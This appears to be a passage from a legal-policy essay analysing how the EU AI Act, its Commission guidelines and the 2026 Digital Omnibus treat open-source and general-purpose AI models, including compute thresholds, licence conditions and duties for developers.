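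The Parliament's negotiators refused to rely on self-regulation alone, arguing in a discussion paper that it "cannot produce safe AI systems" (quoted in Open Future, *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, 2023). They insisted on technical transparency for all general-purpose models, and on binding testing and cybersecurity duties for those that posed systemic risks.

The Parliament got most of what it wanted but made a concession on open models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that a compromise text leaked on 7 December kept binding duties in two tiers but exempted open models from many of them, which the Parliament had declined to do in June. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model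 that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many kinds of system.

### Whether an upload triggered the duties

The duties in Article 28b applied only to providers that made a foundation model available on the market or put it into service. A research lab that just uploaded its model to Hugging Face would have had these duties only if the upload counted as either.

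The lab could have relied on recital 12b of the European Parliament's text, which protected uploads of open-source components and made no exception for foundation models. On the lab's reading, the reference to free and open-source licences in Article 28b(1) would still have had a purpose, because it would have covered companies that released an open model and made money from a platform or paid support around it.

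An authority could have answered that Article 2(5e) expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption. Developers release open models mainly by uploading them, so if uploading never triggered the duties for foundation models, the Parliament would have written rules for open models that few of their developers had to follow.

Under EU case law, an act's articles prevail over its preamble where the two conflict. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot justify an interpretation that clearly contradicts a provision's wording.

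There may not have been a conflict, though. Neither article stated that uploading a model places it on the market, and the binding definition of that term required a commercial activity. A non-profit lab with no income from its model could have relied on that definition, with recital 12b as support. A company that published a model to attract customers would have had a much weaker case. A court would probably have drawn the same distinction, but a volunteer could hardly have been sure of that in 2023.

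The final Act is less favourable to the lab. The European Union (2024) dropped the sentence about placing on the market and replaced recital 12b with recital 103, under which making components available on open repositories "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation". In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed a first upload to a public repository, for download in the EU, as an example of placing a model on the market. The guidelines also make clear that the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the site that hosts it.

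The guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The definition still requires a commercial activity, and the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment, so a non-profit lab could argue that the definition doesn't cover it.

The Commission's test for which models count as general-purpose protects small developers better. A model normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission raised the threshold to this level after consultation because some models below it came from academic groups and non-profits that the Commission did not think the law should cover.

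EleutherAI's 16 research models fall below the threshold. The largest has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifth of the threshold. The Commission also treats different stages of a model's development as one model, so the 154 saved versions of each would not have counted separately.

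### Whether open developers could comply

The day after the Parliament's vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2023) compared the new duties with developers' existing practices in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They found 22 requirements in the Parliament's text and kept the 12 they could judge from public information. Three concerned data, two concerned computing power and energy, four concerned the model itself and three concerned its deployment. The researchers scored the main models of ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points. The two lead authors scored every provider separately and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the whole team then settled the differences.

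Tech Brew (2023) reported that BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, came first with a score of 36, ahead of Google's PaLM 2 with 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 with 25 and Meta's LLaMA with 21. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below 12.

Open and closed developers scored well in different areas. EleutherAI received 19 of the 20 points for data and computing power, details of which companies often keep secret for competitive or legal reasons. Google received 11 of the 12 points for deployment, which is easier to monitor when customers can use a model only through the company's own service. Open models also did worse than closed ones on reducing risks, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). The Parliament wanted providers to explain which risks they had been unable to reduce, but none of the ten did.

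Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible, since a provider that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on every requirement would have scored 42. That conclusion is reasonable for the 12 requirements they tested, most of which are about disclosure, but it doesn't address the volunteers' main complaints, which were about quality management and ten years of record keeping. The researchers warned that they had left out some of the most substantive requirements and that their scores understated the difficulty of complying with all 22.

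LLaMA's score also shows that a developer can release a model's weights widely and still document it badly. This was still a problem in 2025, when a group of MEPs complained that some large companies called their models open source while withholding code and information about the training data.

The final Act dropped most of the duties that volunteers would have struggled to meet. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models don't need a quality management system or an entry in an EU database. They also have no general duty to reduce risks before release, the part of Article 28b that did most to address faults introduced in training. If a lab's language model ranks women lower for engineering jobs, the company that builds a CV-screening tool on it has to find and correct the problem.

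### Licence or capability

Under the Parliament's June 2023 position, duties for foundation models applied regardless of the model's licence or power. The final Act makes these duties depend on both. Its general exemption, Article 2(12), covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, whereas the Parliament's version covered components. The final exemption does not apply to high-risk systems, practices banned under Article 5, or systems with disclosure duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and deepfake generators.

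This exempts developers from very little, because providers of other systems have hardly any duties under the Act beyond taking measures to help their staff learn about AI.

Article 25(4) is more useful to the volunteer who publishes a code library. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help that the suppliers will give. Anyone who publishes tools or components under a free and open-source licence is exempt, except for general-purpose AI models. The exemption restores the binding protection that the Parliament's negotiators had dropped in the spring of 2023. The lab would still need a written agreement with the CV-screening company, but the volunteer would not.

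For openly released general-purpose models, Article 53(2) lifts two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
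| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk if its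 capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These duties last throughout a model's life. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but the provider of an open model can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A developer of a powerful open model therefore has to do most of its risk reduction before release.

Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, reports two objections to a threshold based on computing power. A more capable model isn't necessarily more harmful, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover many more models than the few largest. The second objection is easier to deal with, because the Commission can change the threshold. The first is fair, but crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and using it spares small developers a test they could not afford. Kazeeva cites an estimate that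 reaching 10²⁵ operations cost between $50 million and $100 million, so a volunteer project was unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

People who adapt an open model also have fewer duties than the Parliament proposed in 2023. The Parliament would have applied the duties for generative models to anyone who specialised a foundation model for generative use. Under the final law, the Commission normally treats someone who adapts a model as the provider of a new one only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, their documentation has to cover only the changes. A start-up adapting a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have to use more than 3 × 10²³ of its own to cross that threshold, and few adaptations come near it.

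Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) welcomed the two tiers but objected to the extra exemption for open models. It argued that well-run open projects publish good documentation anyway, and that the exemption would attract companies wanting to avoid documenting their models. Open models could then be less transparent than closed ones. Open Future wanted to keep the exemption for systems and leave models to the two tiers.

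Kazeeva criticises the same exemption for almost the opposite reason. She considers it worth little because a developer must publish nearly all of the information anyway for a model to count as open source.

Both can be right, but about different developers. A project that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition will publish most of what the exemption allows it to withhold. A company that publishes only the minimum must release its weights and describe the model's architecture and use, but does not have to disclose how it tested the model or how much energy the training took. It must summarise the training content, but a closed competitor must give the authorities a fuller account of its data on request and tell its customers about the data too.

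Open Future's objection is therefore strongest for regulators and downstream companies. The public still learns more about an open model in most respects, since Article 53 doesn't require closed developers to publish their technical documentation. But the CV-screening company would have been better off if the lab had been required to document how it tested its model. The lab would already know this, and writing it down takes little work compared with training a model.

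### What counts as open source

Because the exemption now depends on the licence, companies have a reason to call their models open source. A model qualifies under Article 53(2) only if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider publishes the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and usage. The article does not mention the training code or data.

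The Open Source Initiative set a higher standard in late October 2024, almost three months after the Act entered into force. Its definition requires the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Some developers thought this too weak because it does not always require the data itself to be released.

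On 10 April 2025 Benifei and 30 other MEPs from across the political groups wrote to the Commission. Their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), which the Open Source Initiative published, singled out Meta. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited people from using them to train other AI systems and required the most successful businesses built on them to negotiate a special licence. The MEPs wrote that such a model is open only "until a business wants to compete with them". They also argued that without information on code and data, smaller companies could not assess the risks of bias or copyright infringement. They asked the Commission to confirm that such systems are not open source under the Act.

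Three months later the Commission gave the MEPs much of what they wanted on licences. Under its guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, prohibits redistribution, requires a separate licence for some commercial uses, or imposes extra terms above a certain number of users. The guidelines don't name Llama, but the terms the MEPs described clearly would not qualify. The Commission did not add training data to the conditions, and could hardly have done so in guidelines, because the Act leaves it out.

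The Commission also allows safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. The Commission's rule suits this law better than the Open Source Initiative's ban on such restrictions, because a developer who forbids dangerous uses shouldn't face more paperwork than one who allows them. It also partly addresses ALLAI's concern about licences such as the Hippocratic License, although that licence would still have to meet the Commission's conditions.

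A model also loses the exemption if users must pay for access or buy support to use it, or if the provider offers it only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. Providers may sell optional support and premium versions as long as the model itself remains free to use. This is clearer than the Parliament's recital 12b, which did not distinguish between optional and compulsory support.

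Kazeeva objects that open-source licences have always allowed people to sell software, and sees no reason why commercial models should lose the exemption. This objection is weaker now that the Commission allows businesses to earn money around a free model. Her criticism of the drafting is stronger. Recital 102 appears to contain two different tests for an open licence, and the Act never explains what information about architecture or usage a developer has to publish. She fears that companies will produce "openish" models that meet the letter of the law.

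The Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap. Usage information must cover at least a model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a system. For architecture, the Commission requires only enough detail for people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a company can qualify without revealing how it trained the model.

Kazeeva overstates the Act's reach in concluding that in practice it applies fully to open-source projects, except those based outside the EU, which need no representative there. European developers are also exempt from the two documentation duties. The exemption for foreign developers doesn't put European ones at much of a disadvantage, because they never needed a representative. But it does leave the Commission without a local contact when something goes wrong with a foreign open model.

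### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed other parts of Article 2 but not the open-source exemption in paragraph 12, and its recitals contain no mention of changes to the open-source provisions on suppliers or general-purpose models.

A new EU ban still applies to open-source developers, because Article 2(12) does not exempt them from Article 5. The ban covers systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

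Recital 12 of the amending law takes some account of how open models work. Safeguards should withstand circumvention that the provider can foresee and that needs no significant technical modification, so a developer would probably not be responsible for someone who retrained the model to remove them. If people get round the safeguards, the provider's response should be reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The ban applies to systems, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a developer who publishes only a model's weights.

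The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Before the December 2027 date, the company that sells the CV-screening tool does not have to meet the high-risk requirements for the tool or the open-source library inside it.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures are higher than the Parliament had proposed. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, but need not retrain them where that is impossible. Meta, for example, has until then to document the Llama models that the MEPs complained about.
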